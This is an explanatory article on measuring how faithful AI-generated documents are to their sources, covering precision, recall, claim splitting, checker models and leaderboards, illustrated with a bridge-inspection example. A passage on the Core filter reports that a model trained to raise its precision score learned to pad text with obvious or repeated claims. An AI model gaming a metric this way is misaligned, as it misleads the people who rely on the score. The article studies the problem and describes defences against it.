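# Measuring the faithfulness of AI-generated documents to their sources: precision and recall

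## What faithfulness, precision and recall mean for a generated document

People now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write documents that should be based on sources, such as a summary of a patient's record or an encyclopedia article drawn from news stories. These documents can include statements that the sources do not support, and they can leave out facts that the reader needs. Someone who has not read the sources will usually miss both problems, so researchers have developed ways to measure them. Precision is the share of the document's statements that the sources support. Recall, which many papers call coverage, is the share of the needed facts that the document contains.

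Here, "source" means the document or documents that the generated text should be based on. A "page" is one whole generated document, whether a one-paragraph summary or a long report. A "claim" is one statement in the page that someone can check on its own; some papers call it an "atomic fact".

### The bridge example

Suppose that engineers have inspected a road bridge and written a report, and that a council official wants a short page about it from a language model. The inspection report is the source. The official needs ten facts from it:

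1. Engineers inspected the bridge on 12 May 2026.
2. They rated its overall condition as poor.
3. The north girder has a crack.
4. Two of the four bearings have corroded.
5. The river has washed soil away from the east pier.
6. The weight limit is now 18 tonnes.
7. The corroded bearings need replacing by the end of 2026.
8. Repairs will cost about £400,000.
9. One lane will have to close during the repairs.
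10. The next inspection is due in May 2027.

These are the required facts. Drawing up such a list is hard in practice, but this example assumes the list is settled. The inspection report also contains many facts the official doesn't need, such as the year the bridge opened, 1962. The report has no traffic count.

### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is agreement between a page and its source, while factuality is agreement between a page and the world. A page can have either one without the other. If the engineers miscounted and three bearings have corroded, a page that repeats the inspection report's count of two is faithful but false. If a page adds that about 9,000 vehicles cross the bridge each day, and the council's traffic counters confirm the number, the claim is true but unfaithful because nothing in the inspection report supports it.

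Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, make the same distinction. They also warn that some authors take the source itself as the standard of fact, so for them "factuality" and "faithfulness" mean the same thing. Anyone who reads a factuality score therefore has to find out what the evaluators compared the text with.

One practical reason to measure faithfulness separately is that checking factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, while checking faithfulness requires only the evidence that the model was supposed to use, a point that *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) credits to Augenstein and colleagues. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues, 2024) even assumes that the source documents are truthful, and treats checking them as a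 separate job. The drawback is that a document can repeat errors from its source and still score well on faithfulness. If the engineers miscounted the bearings, comparing the page with their report will not reveal the mistake.

Some measures with "fact" in their names also test claims against a chosen source. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) checked whether Wikipedia supported the claims in model-written biographies. They defined support relative to a source that users trust because sources can conflict with one another. Their score approximates factuality only as far as Wikipedia is accurate and complete about the people described.

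### The three verdicts on a claim

A checker, the person or model that compares a claim with the source, can reach three verdicts. A claim is supported if the source backs it, contradicted if the source conflicts with it, and unsupported if the source does neither. A paraphrase or a plain inference from the source counts as supported.

Suppose the language model writes page A for the council official, with eight claims:

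| Claim in page A | Verdict | Required fact covered |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers inspected the bridge on 12 May 2026. | supported | 1 |
| They found it in poor condition overall. | supported | 2 |
| The north girder has a crack. | supported | 3 |
| Two of the four bearings have corroded. | supported | 4 |
| The weight limit is now 18 tonnes. | supported | 6 |
| The bridge opened in 1962. | supported | none |
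| The next inspection is due in May 2028. | contradicted | none |
| About 9,000 vehicles cross the bridge each day. | unsupported | none |

*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) uses the same three-way scheme to check explanations of Formula 1 race strategy against timing data, but replaces the label "unsupported" with "unverifiable". Other evaluators merge the two negative verdicts. Min and colleagues labelled each relevant claim supported or not supported, and only afterwards sorted a sample of 30 not-supported claims by the kind of error. In 13 of them, a single sentence in Wikipedia conflicted with the claim. They called another seven "page-level contradictions", which are harder to distinguish from unsupported claims. One example was the claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Her Wikipedia page does not mention the film, and the film's page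 does not mention her. Min and colleagues treated these omissions as evidence against the claim. Under the definitions above, the claim is unsupported unless the source gives a complete cast list, in which case the missing name conflicts with it.

Many papers call contradicted claims "intrinsic hallucinations" and unsupported claims "extrinsic hallucinations". The terms go back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), for which trained annotators examined one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles. Each article had five summaries, four from neural systems of the time and one from the journalist who wrote the article. In that paper, an intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material that is in the article. For example, one system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor"; the article mentions both Khan and the office but doesn't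 confirm that he had held it. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the article, such as the first name "Nigel" for a politician whom the article calls Zac Goldsmith.

So an intrinsic hallucination did not originally have to contradict the source. The article does not settle whether Khan had been mayor, so that claim is unsupported under the three-verdict scheme. Ji and colleagues later gave the narrower definitions that most papers now repeat. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, as when the source gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved and the summary gives 2021. They call it extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) still uses the terms this way.

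Other papers define "hallucination" differently. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) divides it into factuality and faithfulness types, so a false answer can count as a hallucination even when the model had no source document. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, judges extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data. By that definition, the 9,000 vehicles might not be a hallucination if the traffic figure was in the training data. "Supported", "contradicted" and "unsupported" are safer terms because each describes how a claim relates to a source that the evaluator has.

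### Should a true addition count against the page?

Researchers disagree about whether a summary may add information that its source lacks. Maynez and colleagues thought that adding correct background knowledge is acceptable. Human practice supports this view, since 73% of the journalists' own summaries contained something that the article lacked. One correctly dated a mayoral election to 2016, though the article never gives the year. But when the systems added information that was not in the article (extrinsic hallucinations), it was wrong over 90% of the time.

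That figure describes small models from 2020 and is weak evidence about current ones. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, notes that such additions can often be accurate. Ji and colleagues report that most of the literature is cautious for a different reason, which applies whatever the error rate, because the reader cannot verify the addition from the source. Even if the figure of 9,000 vehicles is right, the council official who wants to know where it came from will not find it in the inspection report. Ji and colleagues add that tolerance for such additions is very low in summarization and higher in open-ended conversation, where a system should also be engaging.

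A faithfulness check marks the addition "unsupported" and lowers precision, whether or not the addition is true. Readers can check its truth separately.

### Precision and recall in document search

Both measures come from information retrieval, the study of how to find documents in a collection. Manning, Raghavan and Schütze (2008), in *References and further reading*, a section of their textbook on the field, trace the two notions to Kent and colleagues in 1955, although the word "precision" came later. Van Rijsbergen (1979), in *Evaluation*, a chapter of his own textbook, writes them with two sets. Let A be the documents in the collection that are relevant to a request, and B the documents that the system retrieves. Then

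precision = |A ∩ B| / |B|

recall = |A ∩ B| / |A|

where the bars mean "the number of documents in" and A ∩ B is the set of documents that are both relevant and retrieved. Precision falls when the system returns junk, and recall falls when it misses things.

Precision usually falls as recall rises. Van Rijsbergen gives figures for a request with 100 relevant documents in the collection. When the system returns only 10 documents, all 10 are relevant, so precision is 1.0 and recall is 0.1. When it returns 266, 80 are relevant, so recall rises to 0.8 and precision falls to 0.3.

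Recall is harder to measure than precision because someone has to know about the relevant documents that the system did not return. *On the history of evaluation in IR* (Robertson, 2008) describes how the librarian Cyril Cleverdon and his colleagues dealt with this in the Cranfield experiments of 1958 to 1966. In the first project, they started from a known document, had its author write a question that it answered, and checked whether a search found that document, which measured only recall. In the second, they tried to find all or nearly all the documents relevant to each question, using judges to mark relevance. People argued a good deal about how far they had succeeded. Evaluators of generated pages face the same difficulty with their lists of required facts.

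### Precision and recall for a page

For a generated page the formulas become

precision = (claims in the page that the source supports) / (all claims in the page)

recall = (required facts that the page states correctly) / (all required facts)

Precision and recall for a generated document resemble the formulas used in document search, but their numerators can differ. In search, both ratios have the same numerator, the number of documents that are relevant and retrieved. Here, precision counts claims in the generated document, while recall counts facts on a list.

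Precision and recall differ for page A. The source supports six of the page's eight claims, so precision is 6/8 = 0.75. The page covers five of the ten required facts, so recall is 5/10 = 0.50. The sixth supported claim, about the year 1962, is not on the list of required facts, so it raises precision but not recall. The wrong inspection date lowers both scores because it contradicts the source and leaves fact 10 uncovered. The traffic figure lowers only precision.

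The numerators can also differ because a page repeats a fact. Mayfield and colleagues give the example of a 16-sentence report on the box-office records of two films. They count sentences for precision and five required facts, which they call nuggets, for recall. They exclude eleven sentences, some because they need no citation. The other five are all correct, so precision is 5/5. But three of those five concern the same nugget, the re-release of *Avatar* in China, so the report covers only three nuggets and recall is 3/5.

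Unlike the formula above, their rules exclude from the precision count any sentence that correctly cites something outside the nuggets. If each claim in page A were a sentence with a citation, this rule would remove the claim about 1962, and precision would be 5/7, or 0.71. Either convention is acceptable, but readers need to know which one each evaluation used before they can compare precision scores.

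Page B makes only two claims: the weight limit is now 18 tonnes, and two of the four bearings have corroded. The source supports both, and both are on the list, so precision is 2/2 = 1.00 and recall is 2/10 = 0.20. Page B has higher precision than page A, but an official who read only page B would not know that the bridge has a cracked girder or what the repairs will cost.

Maynez and colleagues noted in 2020 that a system could do well on a check against the source alone by copying the document's first sentence, which the document always supports. Min and colleagues likewise state that their score measures precision and not recall, so a model that writes fewer facts may score higher. In Santillana's Formula 1 test, the recent model grok-4.3, writing in Portuguese, had the highest precision of the six general-purpose models, 0.89, but covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts.

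A word-for-word copy of the inspection report would score 1.00 on both precision and recall but be useless as a short page. Neither formula accounts for length, so evaluators often impose a limit. Mayfield and colleagues also recommend one, to discourage systems from padding a report to match more nuggets.

### The steps of an evaluation

To measure both precision and recall, evaluators first fix the source and list the required facts. In the framework of Mayfield and colleagues, people write this list, and the system under test never sees it. After the system writes its page, the evaluators split the page into claims, and a checker compares each claim with the source and gives a verdict. Precision is the share of claims that the source supports. For recall, someone checks whether the page states each required fact correctly. If the page has citations, evaluators may also test whether they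 support the sentences they are attached to. The resulting scores are called citation precision and citation recall, though neither measures coverage of the required facts. Some evaluations also combine precision and recall into a single number.

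## Splitting a document into claims that can be checked

One sentence can contain both correct and incorrect facts, so no single verdict on the whole sentence works well. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's sentences in early 2023 contained 4.4 facts on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Earlier evaluators either added a "partly supported" label, which people apply inconsistently, or counted a sentence as supported only if every part of it was. The strict rule gives a sentence with one wrong date the same score, zero, as a sentence that is wrong throughout.

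Evaluators therefore usually split the text into claims and check each one separately. *TriQua* (2026) describes this approach as dominant for long texts. The person or model that does the splitting, here called the splitter, strongly affects the final score.

### FActScore

Most methods in this section build on FActScore (Min et al., 2023). A single text's score is its precision, counted over short claims that each contain one piece of information. A model's FActScore is the average of these scores over the prompts it answers.

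The measure rests on three assumptions:

- Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given fact.
- Every fact matters equally.
- Statements in the source do not conflict or overlap with one another.

Min and colleagues tested the measure on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because this pairing roughly satisfies the assumptions that support is undisputed and that the source is consistent. The assumption that all claims are equally important is harder to defend. In the bridge example, the weight limit and the opening year would count the same, though a mistake about the weight limit could be dangerous.

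The human study covered biographies of 183 people, written by three systems. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each biography into facts, and annotators corrected the split. Other annotators then marked each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Where two people labelled the same text, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. These figures are now out of date because the systems are from 2022 and early 2023.

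The published scores keep irrelevant facts in the denominator, which considerably lowers PerplexityAI's score because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Its labels were 64.9% supported, 11.1% not supported and 14.8% irrelevant, with refusals making up the rest. Its score was therefore 64.9/90.8, or 71.5%. Without the irrelevant facts, it would have been 64.9/76.0, or 85.4%.

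Min and colleagues also automated the procedure. InstructGPT splits the text, a search program finds relevant Wikipedia passages, and a language model labels each fact true or false given those passages. For each of the three systems, the best version came within two percentage points of the human score, but no single version was best for all three.

This automatic version depended on a commercial model for the splitting. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rewrote the software to work with any model from Hugging Face, a public library of models. They compared the splits of four open models with the human-corrected ones. Gemma and Olmo performed almost equally well. They chose Olmo to split the documents because its training data are also public, and Gemma to check the claims.

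They then rescored existing biographies by ten language models. The new scores correlated with the old ones at over 0.99, and the ranking matched that of the original version with ChatGPT as checker. But every score was lower, with GPT-4's falling from 73.1% to 50.1% on the same biographies. A FActScore can therefore rank models reliably, but its absolute value means little unless you know which splitter and checker produced it.

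### Splitting one sentence from the bridge page

Suppose that page A, the bridge summary with eight claims, reads like this:

> Engineers inspected the bridge on 12 May 2026. Worryingly, they found it in poor condition overall, with a crack in the north girder and corrosion in two of its four bearings; the weight limit is now 18 tonnes, and the next inspection is due in May 2028. The bridge opened in 1962. About 9,000 vehicles cross it each day.

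To split the long second sentence, the splitter first finds what is checkable. "Worryingly" is the writer's opinion, so it goes. Then the splitter separates the facts:

1. They found it in poor condition overall.
2. The north girder has a crack.
3. Two of its four bearings have corroded.
4. The weight limit is now 18 tonnes.
5. The next inspection is due in May 2028.

Finally, the splitter replaces pronouns with what they refer to and adds any details the claim needs from the surrounding text. Claim 1 becomes "Engineers found the bridge in poor condition overall on 12 May 2026", and claim 3 becomes "Two of the bridge's four bearings have corroded". The engineers and the date come from the previous sentence, so a splitter that reads one sentence at a time cannot add them. Researchers call this step decontextualization because it makes each claim understandable on its own.

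*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives an example of a program catching a missing name. The input sentence states that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921. A language model splits it at "and", which leaves a second claim beginning with "He". A checking rule flags the pronoun, and a repair rule puts Einstein's name back. The program also looks for dates, numbers and places lost in the split, because losing one can reverse the verdict.

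Splitting can also lose the links between facts. If page A gave the crack as the reason the weight limit fell, separate claims about the limit and the crack would both pass even if the limit fell for another reason. True claims can also mislead when they appear together, which is a problem for the scoring step.

### How a bad split changes the verdict

A missing name can make a supported claim look unsupported. A checker given only "They found it in poor condition overall" may well reject the claim if the inspection report also describes a footbridge in good condition.

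The opposite error happens when the splitter drops a detail that was wrong. Suppose a page tells the official that the corroded bearings need replacing by the end of 2027, but the inspection report gives the end of 2026. If the splitter extracts only "The corroded bearings need replacing", the checker will mark it as supported and miss the wrong date.

*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) measured how often missing context changes a checker's verdict. It took the biographies by 12 models that Min and colleagues had released and had the same checker judge each claim with and without added context. About 19% of the verdicts changed. With context added, 16% of all claims went from unsupported to supported. The checker rejected "She has appeared in several television series", for example, but accepted it once "Susan Sarandon" replaced "She". Only about 3% of claims went from supported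 to unsupported. The checker accepted "She wrote for the school's newspaper" but rejected it when it was rewritten to name Nikole Hannah-Jones and Wesleyan University.

The added context can be wrong. A biography of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera included the true claim that he began his wrestling career. The rewritten claim included another wrestler's real name as his, and the checker rejected it.

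A claim can look complete but leave out context needed to check it. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" doesn't mention electric vehicles, so a checker might find that Smith opposes regulation in healthcare and reject the claim, although that evidence doesn't contradict the original sentence.

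They therefore test whether a claim has enough context by checking whether adding more changes the verdict. For each claim, they write a second version with as much context as possible and search for evidence for both. The claim fails if the verdicts differ, or if both versions are supported but the evidence found for the shorter one doesn't support the fuller one. Roughly a fifth of the claims failed with each of the four splitting methods they compared.

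Recent models make few outright errors when they split text into claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims from 15 responses and found one that misstated the response and 13 (3.2%) that a reader could not understand without context. *VetScore* (2026), a paper on a measure for answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 splits, mostly small shifts in meaning or facts left joined together. Correcting them changed the affected scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120. These samples are small, but they suggest that a good splitter rarely invents content. The larger differences between methods come from choices about what to extract, how much context to add and how finely to split.

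### Adding context without checking it twice

Adding context to a claim creates a problem because the claim then contains more than one fact. "Engineers who inspected the bridge on 12 May 2026 found a crack in the north girder" is easy to understand on its own, but a checker might reject the whole claim because of the date and so mark the crack as an error.

Wanner and colleagues' solution is to keep two versions of each claim. In a single step, a language model produces the short claim and a version with context. The checker receives both versions and the source, with instructions to judge only the short claim. In the Fuerza Guerrera example, the checker accepted the short claim even though the context contained the wrong name.

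They scored the same biographies with several combinations of splitting and context:

| What the checker received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Short claims alone | 33.0% |
| Short claims, with the original sentence as context | 41.5% |
| Claims rewritten to include context | 46.0% |
| Pairs of short and full claims from a single step (DnDScore) | 51.6% |
| Claims split from a rewritten sentence, with that sentence as context | 61.5% |

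The scores span 28.5 percentage points, almost as much as the 29 points between the worst and best systems in the human study by Min and colleagues. This range does not show which version comes closest to human judgment, and a higher score is not necessarily more accurate. For example, rewriting a sentence before splitting it can repeat the same background fact across several claims. In one set of claims about the rapper Dr. Dre, several stated in slightly different words that he was a rapper. Anyone comparing two systems on precision should split both systems' pages in the same way.

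### Choosing which statements to extract

FActScore splits everything in a text into claims. This works for biographies, which consist mostly of facts, but other documents also contain advice, opinions, comparisons and examples. If a page about a bridge uses the word "Worryingly" and the splitter turns it into the claim "The bridge's condition is worrying", an inspection report can't confirm or refute that claim, and the page may lose a point for something that isn't a factual statement.

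*VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, defined as descriptions of a single event or state with all the details, such as time and place, that identify it. The splitter processes each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after it, so that it can replace pronouns while extracting claims.

Song and colleagues compared VeriScore's claims with those of SAFE, an earlier method that adapts FActScore's splitting instructions. Three people judged which method's list had more verifiable and less unverifiable content, and they preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgments. VeriScore also extracted only 0.03 claims per sentence from creative stories, compared with 2.31 from text continuing non-fiction books. VeriScore is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, uses it as its main measure, run with GPT-5.

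Claimify, the method of Metropolitansky and Larson, adds a test for ambiguity. A language model first removes the unverifiable parts of a sentence. It then looks for words or grammar that readers could take in more than one way, and checks whether the context settles the meaning. In their example, a sentence states that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B. This could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context describes a maker of solar panels and a company that saves water on farms, the model can choose a reading. If the context doesn't settle the meaning, Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence. In their tests, this happened to at most 5.4% of sentences.

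They compared Claimify with VeriScore, SAFE and the splitting method behind DnDScore on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. They broke the sentences into small pieces of information, labelled each piece as verifiable or not, and looked for it in the extracted claims. The table gives the results with GPT-4o as the splitter:

| Method | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable pieces captured | Unverifiable pieces left out |
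|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnDScore's splitter | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore's claims include little unverifiable material, but they miss nearly half of the verifiable information. A precision score based on them reflects only part of the page and misses errors in the rest. DnDScore's splitter captures slightly more than Claimify but also includes most of the opinions and other unverifiable material. Claimify has the best balance here, though its own designers made the comparison, using one set of answers. Metropolitansky and Larson call the share of information captured "coverage". It is measured by comparing the claims with the page, so it is separate from recall.

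Leaving out ambiguous sentences also has a drawback, because an evaluator checking a page before publication would want to know which sentences readers could misread. It makes sense to list these sentences for a person to review.

### How granularity moves the score

Page A has four sentences. The source fully supports the first and third. The long second sentence fails because it gives the wrong inspection date, and the fourth fails because the source has no traffic count. Precision is therefore 2/4 by sentence and 6/8 by claim.

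The splitter could go further. "Engineers inspected the bridge on 12 May 2026" could become "Engineers inspected the bridge" and "The inspection took place on 12 May 2026". The claim about the bearings could become "The bridge has four bearings" and "Two of the bearings have corroded". Even the wrong claim yields a correct piece, because "Another inspection is due" is true and only the date is wrong. These three splits add three supported claims:

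| Unit | Supported | Total | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Claim | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Smaller claim | 9 | 11 | 0.82 |

Because of the wrong date, the first method marks the whole long sentence as wrong, while the second marks only one of its five claims as wrong. The page and its errors are the same in every row.

Splitting a document into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags. It can be split into one claim per state, and then further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". For this reason, they leave how finely claims are split out of their quality criteria.

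Keeping details together can make a whole claim count as wrong because of one error. VeriScore would treat "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" as one claim, so if the year were wrong, the document would get no credit for naming the right founder. *TriQua* instead stores a basic statement, such as who founded what, and attaches the year and place as qualifiers. This keeps the context with the claim and lets an evaluator see which part is wrong.

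Finer splitting does not reliably make the verdicts more accurate either. *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on small fact-checking models, tested having the checker judge each part of a claim separately and accept the claim only if every part passed. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, and the results for smaller checkers were mixed. Each claim had two to four parts, so splitting required two to four times as many checks. The paper advises against splitting for this purpose until it brings a clear benefit. That advice applies to verdicts on whole claims, and an evaluator who wants to count the errors on a page, or show a writer where they are, still has to split the document into units of some size.

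The evidence given to the checker may be part of the explanation. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting claims raised F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, by 0.06 on one dataset when each part came with its own matching evidence. When every part came with the evidence for the whole claim, F1 barely changed on that dataset. On another dataset, splitting without matched evidence lowered F1 by 0.07.

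### Splitting only where it helps

Because sentences differ in how many facts they contain, a fixed rule will split some too much and others too little. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) leaves simple sentences whole. Its program turns each sentence into a small network whose points are people, things and dates, with a line between any two that the sentence connects in a factual statement. The checker judges the full sentence if the network is compact and in one piece, but examines each connection if the network is long or in separate pieces. The program then rewrites any connections the checker can't settle as fuller claims and searches for new evidence.

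They tested this on 5,020 sentences from 380 model responses, with verdicts from human annotations. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each verdict so that a checker cannot do well by always answering "supported". On the sentences that all the compared methods covered, ElementCheck scored 0.571 with three verdicts, and VeriScore scored 0.518. When "contradicted" and "unsupported" were merged into one verdict, the scores were 0.738 and 0.744, which is no real difference, so ElementCheck's improvement is in telling contradicted sentences from unsupported ones.

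ElementCheck's gain in efficiency is clearer. It needed about 26 model calls per response, compared with 45 for VeriScore. Choosing which sentences to examine in detail cut the share that needed a second search from 58.6% to 21.4%, with no loss of accuracy. But the evidence for the network itself is weaker. When Wang and colleagues instead sent the same share of sentences to the detailed check at random, balanced accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

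Another approach is to train the splitter to suit its checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) introduced DyDecomp, a trained program that decides when to split further. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) trains the splitter itself. A model with 8 billion parameters first learns from examples generated by one with 405 billion. Further training then rewards it for using the correct format and for producing claims that lead a fixed checker to the right verdict and pass a quality checklist.

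Across six test settings, the trained splitter reached a macro-F1 of 71.8%, a score that gives supported and unsupported cases equal weight. VeriScore's instructions reached 69.8% and FActScore's 65.5% with the same untrained small model. The methods differed far more in the number of claims they produced per text, with 8.1 for the trained splitter, 22.9 for FActScore and 1.7 for DyDecomp. DyDecomp split long chatbot answers so little that the checker caught only 8% of the unsupported ones.

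When Magomere and colleagues left the checklist out of the reward, keeping only the format and the checker's verdicts, the splitter learned to make fewer, broader claims. It did better on text like its training data but worse than the untrained model on a different set. The version trained with the checklist also did worse when paired with a checker it had not trained with. A splitter tuned this way should probably be used with its original checker, and an evaluator who replaces the checker should test the pair again.

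### Repeated and trivial claims

Because FActScore counts every claim equally, adding trivial but correct claims raises a page's precision. If page A also stated that the bridge is a structure, that it has a girder, that it has bearings and that vehicles use it, precision would rise from 6/8 to 10/12, or 0.83. With twelve such claims instead of four, it would reach 18/20, or 0.90. The official would learn nothing new from them, and the inspection date would still be wrong.

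*Core* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can learn to raise its precision score with obvious or repeated statements. When Mistral-7B, a small open model, was trained to write biographies full of obvious statements, its FActScore rose from 54.0% to 83.0%. Training it to repeat easy facts gave 78.0%. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% with obvious statements. This matters most when developers train a model to raise its precision score, because the model will learn any shortcut that raises it.

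The splitter can create padding even from a page whose writer added none. Song and colleagues' annotators found "3.2 is a number" among SAFE's claims. SAFE also split the statement that Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". People who rated splits for Magomere and colleagues found FActScore's as complete as the best, but scored them close to zero for avoiding overlap.

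The remedy of Jiang and colleagues is a filter, called Core, between the splitter and the checker. It gives each claim a weight according to how surprising it is, given statements that are true of almost anyone, such as "this person exists". If P(c) is the estimated probability of claim c given those statements, the weight is

w(c) = −log P(c)

so an obvious claim, with a probability near 1, has a weight near 0. The program then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight, under the condition that no claim in the set follows from another. It also excludes claims that the obvious statements already imply. From "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969" and "Michael Collins was a pilot", it would keep only the longer claim.

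With the filter, Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, close to the original 54.0%. The versions full of obvious statements fell to 36.2%, and the repetitive ones to 21.9%. The filter can make mistakes because it relies on other models to judge which claims follow from others, and Jiang and colleagues don't expect it to prevent every way of inflating the score.

Simpler precautions include removing duplicate claims before scoring and publishing the number of claims next to the precision score, as Min and colleagues recommend. Measuring recall also helps, because obvious statements rarely appear on a list of required facts. Twelve trivial additions would raise page A's precision to 0.90 but leave its recall at 0.50.

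## Deciding whether the source supports a claim

Once the splitter has produced a list of claims, the checker takes them one at a time. For example, page A contains the claim that the next inspection is due in May 2028. The checker searches the inspection report for relevant passages and finds a line giving the date as May 2027. Both statements describe the same event and the years conflict, so the verdict is "contradicted".

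For the claim that about 9,000 vehicles cross the bridge each day, the closest passage is about closing a lane during repairs. It has no traffic count, so the verdict is "unsupported". This verdict is less secure than "supported" or "contradicted" because a checker can't back it up by pointing to a passage. It is right only if the search missed no relevant passage.

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a claim as supported if an ordinary reader would agree with it when it is preceded by the words "According to the document". Like most tests of checkers, this one merges "contradicted" and "unsupported" into one negative verdict. The accuracy figures in this section are for that two-way choice, except in the TREC study. The text uses "unsupported" for both kinds of failure.

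### Entailment, question-and-answer and prompted checkers

Entailment models are trained to decide whether one text follows from another, conflicts with it, or does neither, which matches the three verdicts. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) trace the development of these models in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. SummaC (2022) paired source sentences with summary sentences, scored each pair, and combined the scores. It would do well on the inspection date, which a single source sentence settles, but badly on a claim whose evidence is spread over two sentences. AlignScore (2023) compared claims with longer chunks of the source and was trained on several related tasks. MiniCheck (2024) made up for the shortage of human-labelled training data with artificial examples written by GPT-4.

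Question-and-answer methods compare answers instead of sentences. QAGS (2020) generates questions from the summary, answers each one from both the summary and the source, and compares the answers. For page A, one question would be "When is the next inspection due?", and the two answers would be May 2028 and May 2027. QuestEval (2021) also generates questions from the source to detect omissions.

This design can give a wrong verdict if there is an error in writing the question, answering it or comparing the answers. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, built a modern version to find missing facts. They had to give the language model a unit-conversion tool because it was poor at comparing quantities in different units. They found that a single prompt asking a model to list what was missing did surprisingly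 well against their more complex entailment and question-and-answer methods, though it was less robust and its results were harder to interpret.

The third kind of checker is a general language model that receives the source, the claim and an instruction to judge whether the source supports the claim. Worked examples in the prompt help. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested 12 language models with and without nine examples and found that all but one did better with them. They suspect that it is hard to write an instruction that covers all the edge cases.

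The drawback is cost, since a long page needs many checks. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, checking a response with GPT-4 could easily cost over ten times as much as writing it. In 2026 several companies released decision models, a cheaper alternative that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports that one such model, Jev, costs about $0.05 per thousand claims, compared with $8.93 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

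### Which checkers lead

The main public test is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 human-labelled datasets of news summaries, meeting summaries, answers to questions and Wikipedia sentences. The score is balanced accuracy, averaged over the datasets, and 50 is chance level. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, compare their own system with the published leaders as of 15 November 2026:

| Checker | Design | Balanced accuracy (%) |
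|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | three models combined by fixed rules | 79.5 |
| nimble-v4-max | decision model | 79.5 |
| Clef | decision model | 79.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | decision model | 78.7 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | decision model | 78.7 |
| d1-ultra | decision model | 78.5 |

Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they published its verdict on each of the 29,320 test claims, so others can check the score. The score's 95% confidence interval runs from 78.5 to 80.5, so the order of the systems in the table is weak evidence of which is better.

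General language models do about as well. An unnamed frontier model, one of GauntletScore's three components, scored 79.6 alone on a sample of 2,992 claims, while the full system scored 80.0. GPT-6 Astra scored only 73.8 on 495 claims (do Rosario and Atef), but Jev scored 73.3 on the same claims and 78.7 on the leaderboard, so the low figure probably comes from the sample. Small specialized models are competitive too. Si and colleagues report that FaithLens, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3. Their average includes a twelfth dataset, so it does not belong in the table.

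Checkers with similar balanced accuracy can make quite different errors. GauntletScore accepts 81.9% of supported claims and rejects 77.2% of unsupported ones. One of its components, a decision model that Hobbs and Hinson call Reader A, accepts 89.1% and rejects 66.6%. In the test by Do Rosario and Atef, Jev accepted 23% of the unsupported claims and GPT-6 Astra accepted 14%, although their scores were almost equal. Someone checking a medical summary before publication would want the stricter checker, even if it wrongly rejected more supported claims.

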